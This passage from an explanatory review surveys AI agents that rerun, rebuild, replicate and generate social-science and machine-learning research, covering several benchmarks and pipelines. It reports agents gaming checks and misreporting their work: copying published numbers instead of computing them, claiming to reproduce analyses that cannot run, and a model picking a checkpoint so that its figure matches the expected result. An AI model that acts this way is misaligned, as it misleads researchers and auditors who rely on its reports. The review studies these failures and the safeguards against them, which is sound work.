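Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the original paper in the folder. Claude Code's overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5%, but its accuracy on the impossible questions fell from 100% to 63.3% (11 wrong answers out of 30 over three runs). Codex's accuracy on those questions fell to 90%. The paper contains the number each question asks for, so an agent that can't compute it can still copy it. Copying would also give the right answer to ordinary questions, which may explain some of the overall gain. There were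 only ten impossible questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But this mistake is serious in an audit, because the agent reports that it reproduced an analysis that nobody can run.

Agents have improved quickly on CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At its hardest level, the agent has to install the software and run the code with little more than a README file to guide it. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent scored 19% at this level in 2024, using GPT-4o, and that the same scaffold later reached 51.1% with Claude Opus 4.1. When they ran Claude Code and Codex on the 28 social science papers, both agents scored 100%.

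That perfect score came on papers from Code Ocean, which requires authors to submit a working software environment, so they are easier to rerun than most. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles and authors' names, Claude Code fell to 88.9% of tasks and Codex to 76.5%. They suspect that the agents had retrieved some answers instead of computing them. Codex also completed every task when the names were visible but failed to complete 16.7% once they were removed. Removing names shouldn't make code harder to run, so either Codex had been answering some questions without running everything, or the editing damaged some of the packages.

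Running code is also easier than judging the result. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), an agent is given a paper, its replication package and a list of major findings, and must rate the paper's reproducibility on a four-point scale. The 112 papers include both strong and weak ones. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. That result predates the coding agents they tested themselves, so the newest systems may do better.

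### Rerunning 384 political science studies

Benchmarks use packages that someone has already found to work. To learn how often published work can be rerun, Xu and Yang sampled 384 quantitative papers published in three leading political science journals from 2010 to 2025. They found no replication package for 109 of them, and restricted data ruled out another 24. Their workflow matched every coefficient in the main regression tables for 237 of the remaining 251 papers (94.4%), though it first had to fix coding errors in ten of the 237. It matched most of the coefficients in 11 of the other 14 papers and half or fewer in three.

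Missing files therefore caused far more failures than bad code or a weak agent. The three journals tightened their data-sharing rules in 2015 and 2016. After weighting the sample to represent all 3,464 papers, Xu and Yang estimate that the fully reproducible share rose from 29.6% before the new rules to 79.8% after. They attribute most of the increase to journals checking code before publication. The timing fits that explanation, but other research habits also changed in those years.

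The 94.4% covers less than "fully reproducible" suggests. The workflow doesn't check figures, and it compares coefficients but not standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, so a paper could pass with incorrect significance tests. The developers also added a rule whenever they met a new kind of recurring failure, so the workflow might do somewhat worse on packages unlike those it has already processed.

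Even so, rerunning is the closest of these tasks to being automated. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study by hand at ten leading economics journals. At that price, reproducing the 251 usable packages by hand would have cost more than $90,000.

### Rebuilding an analysis without the code

If a paper describes an analysis as excluding people under 18 but the code excludes people under 21, rerunning the code will still reproduce the published numbers. Rebuilding the analysis from the description can expose the discrepancy, but it is hard to decide how much of the paper the agent may see.

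In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a 1996 sociology paper by Bryson about the kinds of music people dislike, along with the survey data and codebook. Their system had access to all of this, including the paper's results. It writes code, runs it, scores the output from 0 to 100 for similarity to the published table, and revises the code, up to 100 times.

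Its best scores for the three tables were 74, 63 and 85, and it reached 95 for the one figure. For the first table, the 18th attempt scored best, and the next 82 didn't improve on it. One obstacle was that the paper doesn't explain how Bryson identified Hispanic respondents. An early attempt coded that variable as missing for 93% of the sample, which left 37 people in one of the models. The whole exercise cost about $55. Two students who did the same work by hand needed about 45 hours and got results of similar quality.

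A system that keeps changing its code until its numbers match the paper's may end up with a different analysis that happens to fit. Kubota and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such a match is still useful because it shows that the paper left something out. The students noticed the same risk in their own work and called it "force-fitting". Still, a match the system searched for is weaker evidence than one it reached without knowing the published numbers.

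Kohler and colleagues therefore hide the target. In early versions of their system the agents could see the results, and often copied them. The final version has four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the whole paper and writes a description of the methods without any results. It also copies each table with the numbers removed, leaving only the row and column labels. Another call picks out the data files, in the least processed form available.
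2. **Reimplementation.** An agent receives the description, the blank tables and the data. It writes a Python script for each table to fill in the blanks. It may not open the paper or the original code, and two audits look for violations. One examines the files and web addresses that the agent opened, and the other looks for results that it typed in instead of calculating.
3. **Evaluation.** A program compares each number with the original and grades it. An A means a difference of at most 2%, and a B at most 20%. A number with the wrong sign gets an E.
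4. **Explanation.** A separate agent, which can see both sets of code, looks for the cause of each discrepancy.

They tested the system on 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible. The original code averages more than 5,000 lines per paper, and none of the papers used mainly Python, so the agents couldn't simply have reproduced memorised scripts.

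The best combination was GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold. Its coefficients had the same sign as the originals 91% of the time, while always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The same model in a simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, got 78%. OpenCode used far more computation and took more than twice as many actions per paper as the other setups, which Kohler and colleagues think explains at least part of its lead. These percentages cover only the coefficients that the agent produced. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 produced 81% of the published coefficients, so it got the sign right for roughly 74% of the total.

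More than 80% of its coefficients also fell within the original 95% confidence interval. This is a generous standard for a reimplementation, because a confidence interval allows for sampling variation and here the sample is the same. By the stricter letter grades, the best systems reproduced more than a fifth of the tables almost exactly and more than 60% with an average grade of B or better. Some large discrepancies were harmless, such as a result in cents where the paper had used dollars.

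### Why reimplementations fail

The explanation step most often traced problems to the paper's description, which was incomplete or contradicted the code. The agents' own mistakes were the second most common cause. Missing data and errors in the extraction step caused most of the remaining problems.

One paper's dataset identifies political parties by numerical codes that the text doesn't explain. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats and got a C for the table. OpenCode correctly assumed 200 and got a B. Another paper reports an F-statistic, a measure of how well part of a model fits, without specifying which of several versions it is. Claude Code used its software's default and got a D, while OpenCode worked out the right version.

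A strong agent can therefore hide a gap in a paper by correctly guessing the missing details. A journal that used such an agent to test whether papers describe their methods properly would need to examine the agent's assumptions as well as its results. The causes assigned to failures are also less certain than the scores, because one language model assigned them and another checked them.

If a single run fails to match a published number, that is weak evidence against the paper, because results can change from run to run. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the systems three times on 20 papers. The grades of more than 80% of the tables varied by at most one letter, but about half of the individual coefficients differed between runs by a statistically significant amount.

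### How independent are the agent's answers?

Holtdirk and colleagues tried a looser kind of reimplementation on 180 studies from the SCORE programme. Their agent received one claim from a paper, the data, and the paper's full text, including the results. It was told to choose one reasonable analysis, write the code, and report the statistic the code produced rather than copy the published one. Claude Opus 4.7 analysed each study five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

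To compare different kinds of analysis, they converted the results to Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals vary. A d of 0.5 means the average person in one group scores half a standard deviation above the average in the other. Eleven studies yielded no usable estimate. In the other 169, the agent reached the same conclusion as the original study 80% of the time, but its effect size was within 0.05 of the published one in only 24% of the studies and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 came this close somewhat more often, with 34% within 0.05 and 58% within 0.20.

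Part of the shortfall arose because the original data were unavailable for some studies. The agent had to use data from a later replication instead, which can give a different answer even when the analysis is correct. Among 82 studies that mostly had their original data, the agent came within 0.05 in 40% and reached the same conclusion in 95%.

Human analysts had already reanalysed those 82 studies in the project by Aczel and colleagues. Their average estimates came within 0.05 of the published effect in 28% of the studies, and they reached the same conclusion in 83%. Within the wider margin of 0.20, the agent matched the published effect in 65% of the studies and the humans in 66%. Holtdirk and colleagues warn against concluding from this comparison that the agent did better, because the humans were free to choose analyses that differed from the published ones.

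The rate of matching conclusions is also hard to interpret, because a higher rate could mean better analysis or more deference to the original study. The original authors had endorsed every claim, so an agent that always agreed with them would score 100%. The agent knew the claim before it began, and one of the three conclusions it could submit was "same conclusion as original study".

When Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section, the share of estimates within 0.05 stayed at 24%. When they gave the agent only the abstract, the share was 22%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is surprising, since the methods section should tell the agent which people to include and which variables to use.

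Copying can't explain much of the agent's success, because an abstract rarely gives the exact test statistic and the agent did about as well without the results section as with it. Memory doesn't seem to explain it either. When Holtdirk and colleagues asked the model about each paper without providing data, it identified 14 of the 180 as familiar, and none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published one. They add that earlier exposure to a paper might still help a model choose a suitable analysis.

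These results suggest that the claim and the structure of the dataset guide most of the agent's choices. In every condition, the agent received the claim in one plain sentence. A shared dataset may also have few variables that fit the claim, and the authors may already have cleaned it and removed the cases they didn't want. If so, the agent inherits many of the authors' decisions without reading about them. Its success is then weak evidence that the methods section is adequate, and the agent can't detect mistakes the authors made while preparing the data.

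Second, the agent's estimates correlated more strongly with the published effects than with the human reanalyses. Across the 82 studies, the correlation was 0.46 with the published effects and 0.11 with the human estimates, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the human estimates was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An agent that had the full paper and was told to use its methods section should come closer to the published analysis than people who were free to choose their own approach. This is desirable for a close reimplementation but a drawback for a robustness check, because an agent that tends to make the authors' choices adds little to what they already reported.

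Seeing the published result could also have biased the agent towards it. The abstract-only test is evidence against this being the main explanation, but Holtdirk and colleagues report the two correlations only for when the agent had the full paper. Repeating the comparison with the abstract alone would help to separate the influence of the printed results from a shared preference for conventional analyses. Kohler and colleagues' blank tables keep printed results from influencing the agent but don't rule out that shared preference.

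Using several models may not solve the problem. On 85% of the studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 either both recovered the published effect to within 0.05 or both failed to. Given their individual success rates, they would have agreed on about 58% if their successes had been unrelated. Some of the extra agreement must come from the studies themselves, since those without original data are harder for any model. The rest could come from the models working in similar ways, in which case a second model's confirmation is weaker evidence than confirmation from a human analyst who works differently.

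## Can a machine replicate a finding with new data?

An agent that reruns or rebuilds an analysis uses the original study's data. If that sample was unrepresentative, every reanalysis has the same problem, and only new data can reveal it. To replicate a study, an agent has to find or create new data, decide whether they test the same claim, and interpret any difference in the results.

Deciding what tests the same claim is hard for people too. Tyner and colleagues give an example in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, their paper on the SCORE programme's replications. If an American study from 2009 had measured how people reacted to President Obama, someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the country where the participants live. The right choice depends on whether the claim was about Obama, sitting presidents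 or leaders in general, and the original authors may not have said which. Before a SCORE replication began, such choices were examined by reviewers, who included an original author if one agreed to take part.

A mismatch is also hard to interpret. In SCORE, 49% of 164 papers replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant effect in the original direction, but the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria. A failed replication doesn't necessarily mean that the original claim was wrong. Tyner and colleagues warn that a successful one doesn't prove the claim right either, since both studies may share a faulty measure. When an agent does the work, its own bugs could also cause a mismatch.

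### Existing datasets

For 66 of the 164 papers, the SCORE teams worked with existing data that the original authors hadn't used. This approach suits an AI agent because all the work happens on a computer.

Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, tested agents on 39 claims from SCORE. Human teams had already tested each claim on new data, and 19 of the 39 had failed. An agent that always sided with the original authors would therefore be right only 51% of the time, not 100% as in Holtdirk and colleagues' reanalysis of SCORE studies. The benchmark has three stages:

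1. **Extraction.** The agent reads the paper, records the details of the claim, data and method, and searches the web for new data.
2. **Generation.** It writes a plan, sets up the software and runs the analysis.
3. **Interpretation.** It compares the result with the criteria for success and decides whether the claim replicated.

The agents did worst at finding data. Human replicators had found data online for 19 of the studies. GPT-5, the best of the four main models, found at least one of the right sources for 12 of them and all the necessary sources for only three. Only about 7% of the links it returned were correct. Only sources that the human team used counted as correct, so a different dataset that tested the claim equally well would be scored as a miss.

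People struggle with similar work. When SCORE teams tried to reproduce studies by rebuilding the original dataset from public sources, they got approximately the published result 38% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science. When they had the original data and code, they did so 91% of the time.

The benchmark gave the agent the human replicators' data for the second stage, regardless of what the agent had found itself, and in the main test it also provided their code. GPT-5 then scored 95 out of 100 for running the analysis and reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 claims (77%). OpenAI's o3 matched the humans on 26 claims and GPT-5-mini on 19, which is no better than guessing.

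The 77% therefore mostly measures rerunning and interpretation. An agent with the same data and code as the human team should reach the same verdict every time, so the nine mismatches point to failures by the agent rather than reasonable differences of opinion. In one run, an agent was translating a script from R to Python when the script crashed because it had not loaded any data. The agent guessed a file name. A file with that name existed but held the wrong version of the data, so the script ran without an error and led to the wrong conclusion.

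All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and a case from January 2026 suggests that newer agents gather data better. In *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, Straus and Hall (2026) audited Claude Code's attempt to extend a 2020 study of voting by mail to the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024. Hall, a co-author of the 2020 study, set the task, and Straus checked the result by collecting the data himself.

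Claude Code correctly worked out when 29 of 30 California counties had adopted a new voting law. It got the remaining county wrong, as Straus had on his first try. Where both collected the same election results, their figures were almost identical. But Claude Code left out several races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington that the original design called for. This is only one study. The agent had detailed instructions and it was clear what data it needed, whereas finding a suitable dataset for an unfamiliar claim is harder.

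### Repeating computer experiments

Repeating a machine-learning experiment also produces new data. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues compare with their own, was an early test of whether agents can do this. It covers 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents start from the paper, and a language model grades their work on 8,316 items.

By August 2026, researchers were also using such tasks to train agents. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduced Replica, which has 310 tasks based on 100 well-known papers. Each task removes one figure from a paper, and the agent has to recreate it by running the experiment. The agent has an hour and one-seventh of a high-end graphics chip. If the full experiment needs more than that, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the claim.

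No exact answer exists for a scaled-down experiment, so language models do the grading. Claude Opus 4.7 first reads the paper, without the missing figure, and writes a rubric for the task. GPT-5.5 then acts as the judge. It has ten minutes to inspect the agent's code, log and figure alongside the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It gives five scores between 0 and 1, which cover:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
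- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it followed its instructions without cheating

Falck and colleagues used the average of these scores as the reward for training Faraday, an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Faraday tried each task eight times per round, and the training made the choices in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. The judge also estimated how much each step had contributed to the score. When the researchers removed these estimates late in training, performance collapsed.

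Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 machine-learning tasks it had trained on. It also outscored both on 60% of 68 new tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Its average score on the new tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

Faraday had help, because it can delegate programming to GPT-5.5, a model that may be more than a hundred times larger. The comparison shows that a small model can learn to direct a large one better than the large one directs itself. Faraday's advantage came from its training, since the untrained Qwen model had the same help and scored lowest.

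Faraday's attempts to replicate a 2002 paper show what it learned. In the paper, small neural networks learn to produce a regular on-off signal. When training failed, Faraday's coding tool tried to build the network by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, used special starting values and extra training targets to push the network towards the right signal, then chose a saved version that happened to show the desired result. Its figure might look right, but its experiment can't test the paper's claim because it was set up to give the expected answer.

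The judge's scores call for some caution. On tasks where two versions of the judge disagreed most, the rubric judge's rankings correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.19, where 1 means identical order). The experts also disagreed with one another (0.30). In a second study, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases where the judge had given it a strong advantage. Falck and colleagues point out that this can't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

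Faraday also failed to replicate several results that the team is confident are sound, and the team doesn't treat its failures as evidence against any paper. With only an hour and a fraction of a chip, Faraday may have run experiments too small to reproduce the results. A success is therefore more informative than a failure, provided the agent ran a real test.

### Experiments on people and materials

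For the other 98 papers, the SCORE teams had to collect new data. Current tests of agents mostly don't require this. Faraday had no laboratory equipment, and ReplicatorBench supplies finished data for its 19 experimental studies because human teams had to run those experiments. Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues call for new benchmarks in which agents must collect the data.

An agent could help replicate the black plastic study by planning which utensils to sample and analysing the readings. Someone would still have to buy the utensils and get them to a laboratory. Robots can do routine laboratory steps such as moving liquids and loading samples, but people usually have to set up the equipment, supply the materials and deal with anything unexpected.

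Some researchers have tried replacing human subjects with a language model. They give the model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, followed by the survey question or experimental scenario. They repeat this with many descriptions and analyse the answers as if they came from a human sample. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on using simulations to improve experiments, describes early results. Argyle and colleagues found that models given such backstories could match the response patterns of human subgroups. Aher and colleagues reproduced several classic effects but found that the simulated people could be unrealistically accurate.

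In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) took a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be, turned each human observation into a prompt, and had models give a rating from 0 to 10. They then ran the same statistical analysis on the human and model answers. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects, and how they differed between groups or conditions, varied from model to model and didn't consistently match the human data.

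A language model may also reproduce the result of a well-known experiment from memory. Models learn from text such as textbooks and articles, which have described studies like Milgram's work on obedience for decades. A model can therefore give the expected answer even if it can't predict how people would behave in a new situation.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by changing a few words in a question so that it meant something quite different. They found notable gaps between the models' answers and people's, even for CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on responses from psychology experiments. They recommend checking models against human answers in every new application, but this requires collecting the human data that the simulation was meant to replace.

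A simulation is better understood as a forecast of what people would do than as a replication. Even if the results agree perfectly, nobody has observed any new people. If textbooks report a false finding, a model may repeat it, and the simulation will seem to confirm it. A simulation can help researchers choose or improve an experiment, but they still have to run it.

### Forecasting whether a study would replicate

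A forecast can help funders and researchers decide which studies to test, even if it adds no evidence about the claim itself. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used simulated participants to try to tell which of 14 studies had replicated. Their best model reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 77%. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so always predicting success would give an F1 of 78% for successes. The test is too small and uneven to show much.

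SCORE tested forecasts on a larger scale. Its two methods for collecting human predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, according to the Center for Open Science. The three automated methods did much worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* that these methods failed to distinguish claims that replicate from claims that don't.

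One of those approaches used a market of trading bots. The bots buy contracts that pay out either if a study replicates or if it doesn't, and the final price is the forecast. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained bots on 402 earlier replications and tested them on 30 new claims. The bots predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. When human researchers traded alongside the bots, the market got 16 right. Chakravorti and colleagues favour the mixed markets because their prices were closer to the outcomes in four of the six fields, but neither kind of market was much more accurate than a coin toss.

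The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition for automated forecasts. It graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a successful replication, 0 for a failed one). An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
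|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second, when teams could train on the first round's outcomes. The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project, and many forecasts were overconfident. These results count only each team's best model, which inflates the scores of teams that submitted several.

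The forecasts are somewhat informative, but the organisers want models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on their forecasts. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times in April 2026 that AI would have to get "a lot more accurate to use on its own."

### One claim, two fair tests

The 2020 study that Claude Code extended claims that mailing every voter a ballot doesn't help either party. It covers counties in California, Utah and Washington from 1996 to 2018. It compares the change in Democratic vote share in counties that began mailing everyone a ballot with the change in counties that hadn't yet. To add later elections, an analyst has to record which counties had universal mail voting in each one.

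Through 2018, the only California counties with universal mail voting were the five that had adopted the Voter's Choice Act. By 2024, 30 counties had adopted it. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the state guaranteed every voter a mail ballot for the 2020 election, and it later made this permanent. An analyst adding new data can follow the original study's rule and count only the counties that adopted the Act, or count every county where all voters are guaranteed a mail ballot, which includes all of California from 2020.

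Straus built both datasets. In the analysis Straus and Hall treat as the main one, going by the Act gives a Democratic gain of 0.4 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant. Going by who received a ballot gives a gain of 0.9 points, significant at the lenient 10% level. The original estimate was 0.7 points, also significant at that level.

The first dataset lists some counties as lacking universal mail voting even though everyone there was getting a ballot. In the second, every county has universal mail voting from 2020 on, which removes most of the contrast the design depends on. Both datasets also combine the new elections with the old ones, so neither is fully independent of the original study. SCORE excluded such replications from its main results.

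The first result fits the claim of no effect better, while the second is slightly closer to the original number. SCORE's usual criterion doesn't help choose between them, because it requires a significant effect and the claim is that there isn't one. Claude Code relied on the Act and reported 0.3 points. Straus and Hall also found that it hadn't recorded its decisions about the data in enough detail, which makes it harder for others to see where it could have chosen differently.

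## How does an AI system produce a study from scratch?

When Claude Code extended the mail-voting study, Hall had chosen the question and the design came from the original paper. A system that produces a new study has to come up with the question and design itself, run the analysis and write the paper. People still always give it a starting point, such as working code, a database or a published result to beat, and this largely determines what kind of study it produces.

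### Starting from a code template

The AI Scientist is a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) introduced the original version, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) added one that needs less human preparation. Both versions work only on machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

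Before the original version can start, a person writes a code template, a small program that trains a model and records how well the model performs. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. The person also supplies plotting code and a blank conference paper. By writing the template, the person chooses the area of research, and the system decides what to investigate within it.

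A language model then proposes ideas. For each idea, it writes a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and rates it from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The ideas go into an archive that the model is given when it proposes the next one, so later ideas can vary or extend earlier ones. The model also searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds and discards any idea too similar to existing work. People write the prompt, which tells the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish.

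For each idea it pursues, the system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the template's code for each experiment. If the code crashes or runs for more than two hours, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. After each experiment the system writes notes in a journal, which it uses to plan the next one.

Aider then edits the plotting code to produce figures and fills in the blank paper section by section. It works from the notes and is told to use only real results. The 2024 version can't view its figures, so it relies on written descriptions of them. The system runs up to 20 more rounds of searching to find references and write the section on related work. Finally, it cuts repetition and fixes any errors that stop the document from compiling.

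An automated reviewer scores the finished paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The reviewer is a language model that follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the 2026 study, it writes five reviews, and another model call combines them into one decision. The original system can also add the score to its archive, where it influences later ideas. Lu and colleagues put the cost at less than $15 per paper.

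### Searching a tree of experiments

A template limits the system to research that builds on existing code. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an early report on the system's successor, reports that the original also tended to run short-sighted experiments. The successor writes its own code and explores several directions at once.

It begins with a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract. People supply a broad topic and a list of ten example datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository, and they can add other datasets. The system then builds a tree of experiments. Each node in the tree is one attempt, with its plan, code, results and figures. The tree grows in a repeating cycle:

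1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and code for a new node, and the system runs the code for up to an hour.
2. If the code crashes, the system labels the node "buggy". If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the figures. An unclear label or a missing legend also makes the node buggy.
3. The system picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise GPT-4o picks the most promising working node, based on its scores, how its training went and the quality of its figures.
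4. Each chosen node gets a "child", a new attempt that repairs or improves the code of its parent.

The system can abandon a weak branch by not extending it. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node to start the next stage's tree, and the system drops the other branches.

The first of four stages ends when a basic version of the experiment works. The second tunes the training settings until results are stable and the code has run on at least two datasets. The third carries out the main research plan. The fourth runs ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it matters. The last two stages each end when their computing budget runs out, whether or not the evidence settles the question.

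In one run that Lu and colleagues illustrate, the system studied whether slowing part of a network's learning would stop it from relying on shortcuts. The first node built a set of handwritten digits whose colours correlated with the right answer. Later nodes fixed a crash, balanced the colours across digits, and added photographs of faces and birds. The ablations varied details such as the length of a warm-up period.

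Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random starting values, and others average the results. This helps show whether a result was a fluke. But the system gives priority to nodes with better scores, so the paper may report the best of many attempts, which can amount to specification search.

A reasoning model writes the manuscript, and the image-reading model checks that the captions match the figures. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

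People did more when Lu and colleagues tested the system by submitting papers to a conference workshop. They gave it the workshop's theme, kept the most promising outputs at each stage, and selected three papers. They checked that the ideas suited the workshop, the code implemented them correctly and the formatting was right, but didn't edit the papers. They point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. The cost of each usable paper therefore depends on how many papers people discard to get it.

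### Finding a result first and explaining it afterwards

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, built a pipeline that finds a statistical result before it has a hypothesis. The two finance professors chose the topic, which was whether figures in company accounts predict stock returns. They also chose the database and the tests. Ordinary statistical software then combined accounting figures into 31,460 possible predictors, or signals, and filtered them:

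| Filter | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All combinations of accounting figures | 31,460 |
| Not redundant, with enough companies and at least 30 years of data | 17,074 |
| Returns differ significantly when the signal sorts stocks into ten groups | 7,102 |
| Returns also differ with five groups | 1,249 |
| The difference survives two changes that reduce the influence of small companies | 640 |
| It survives adjustment for six known influences on returns | 183 |
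| It holds up against closely related predictors that are already known | 96 |

Language models were used only after this. GPT-3.5 named each signal, such as "Operating Liquidity Margin" for current assets divided by a measure of earnings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a standard report of the test results and wrote the paper's text, including about 300 words of "hypothesis development" in the introduction. It wrote three versions for each signal, each with a different economic explanation, for a total of 288 papers. Novy-Marx and Velikov list the papers under the author name I. M. Harking.

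The name refers to HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Results can disprove a prediction made in advance, but not an explanation written to fit them. If a signal had predicted low returns instead of high ones, Claude could have written a theory for that too. The match between theory and data in these papers is therefore no evidence for the theory, and the data give no reason to prefer one of the three versions, since Claude wrote them all to fit the same numbers.

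HARKing also hides how many results someone looked at. If none of the 17,074 signals had any predictive power, about 850 would still pass a single test at the usual 5% level. The later filters make a fluke less likely, but a reader who sees only one hypothesis and a matching result can't tell that the result came from a search.

Novy-Marx and Velikov think an explanation can have value even if it comes after the data. According to legend, Newton developed his theory of gravity after seeing an apple fall, but the theory also made predictions about planets and tides that others could test. They suggest judging an economic explanation partly by what it predicts beyond the original finding. They also cite Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who found that only about half of the predictive power of stock-return signals persists in new data, whether the signals come from data mining or from peer-reviewed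 papers. If so, the published theories have been little help in separating lasting patterns from temporary ones.

In the 2025 version, the search and tests took about a day of computing and the writing took minutes. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2026), has 95 signals. According to a summary on Velikov's website, the models wrote four papers for each signal, which makes 380. Penn State, where Velikov works, gives the total time as roughly 12 hours, or about two minutes per paper.

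### Starting from a policy question

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) also writes papers from existing data, but its agents start with a policy question. David Yanagizawa-Drott, who co-wrote the *Verifying the Verifiers* benchmark of errors in economics papers, launched it at the University of Zurich in early 2026. According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), he did so because most policies are never rigorously evaluated.

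Claude Code proposes ideas, downloads data from public sources such as the US Census Bureau, writes the analysis in the statistical language R, drafts the paper and revises it. SourcePulse's *ape-papers* lists two of the research designs. One is difference-in-differences, which the mail-voting study used to compare counties. The other is regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as an income limit for a benefit.

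*Project APE*, a summary of the method, describes how 11 models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, so that no model evaluates its own work. Each paper then enters a tournament against published economics papers. A language model compares two papers at a time without being told which one a machine wrote, and the project swaps their order in case its judgement is biased towards whichever comes first.

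Choosing the question first makes HARKing less likely, because the agent commits to a topic before it has an estimate. But the agent knows the results when it revises the paper, and could still change the hypothesis or the analysis to suit them.

### Starting from a published score

Many machine-learning papers propose a method and report its score on a benchmark, a standard set of data and measures. This gives an automated system a clear target. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a problem from a recent paper and tries to beat the paper's method.

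ScientistTwo worked on 107 problems taken from papers at three leading conferences, 64 of them from ICML 2026 spotlight papers. People had therefore chosen the problems, and the code came from the papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the tasks also came with datasets and measures that a program can compute. ScientistTwo had to produce a new method, the evidence for it and the paper.

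One agent lists the weaknesses of the published method, and others propose fixes and rank them by novelty. A coding agent first reproduces the method on a small part of the benchmark, then tries a new idea on the same part. A critic agent compares the results and can drop the idea, approve it for the full benchmark, or send it back for up to two rounds of adjustment.

Each round of the search tests two ideas. The system mixes unused proposals with ideas it has developed from earlier successes and failures, to avoid getting stuck on variations of one approach. It stops after four successful ideas or four rounds. If nothing has worked, it gives up on the problem. Otherwise it picks the best idea and runs ablations.

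The ablations can lead the critic to reject an idea that would have passed on its scores alone. In one case, an idea for classifying medical signals beat the published method on five of six measures. The ablations showed that the gain came mainly from two general training techniques rather than the new design, so the critic rejected the idea.

When an idea passes, ScientistTwo drafts a paper and sends it to a simulated reviewer. If the score is below 8 out of 10, a "rebuttal" agent runs further experiments to answer the criticisms and another agent revises the paper, for up to two rounds. A final reviewer can then ask for one more change to the method, which the system keeps only if it improves the results.

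Producing a paper with ScientistTwo cost $3,765 on average, including computer rental, and took two to three days. This is about 250 times the cost that Lu and colleagues reported in 2024, probably in large part because ScientistTwo runs many more and larger experiments. The average covers 33 problems from NeurIPS papers. ScientistTwo tried 38 problems from that conference and succeeded on 33, so the average probably leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

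### The four audits

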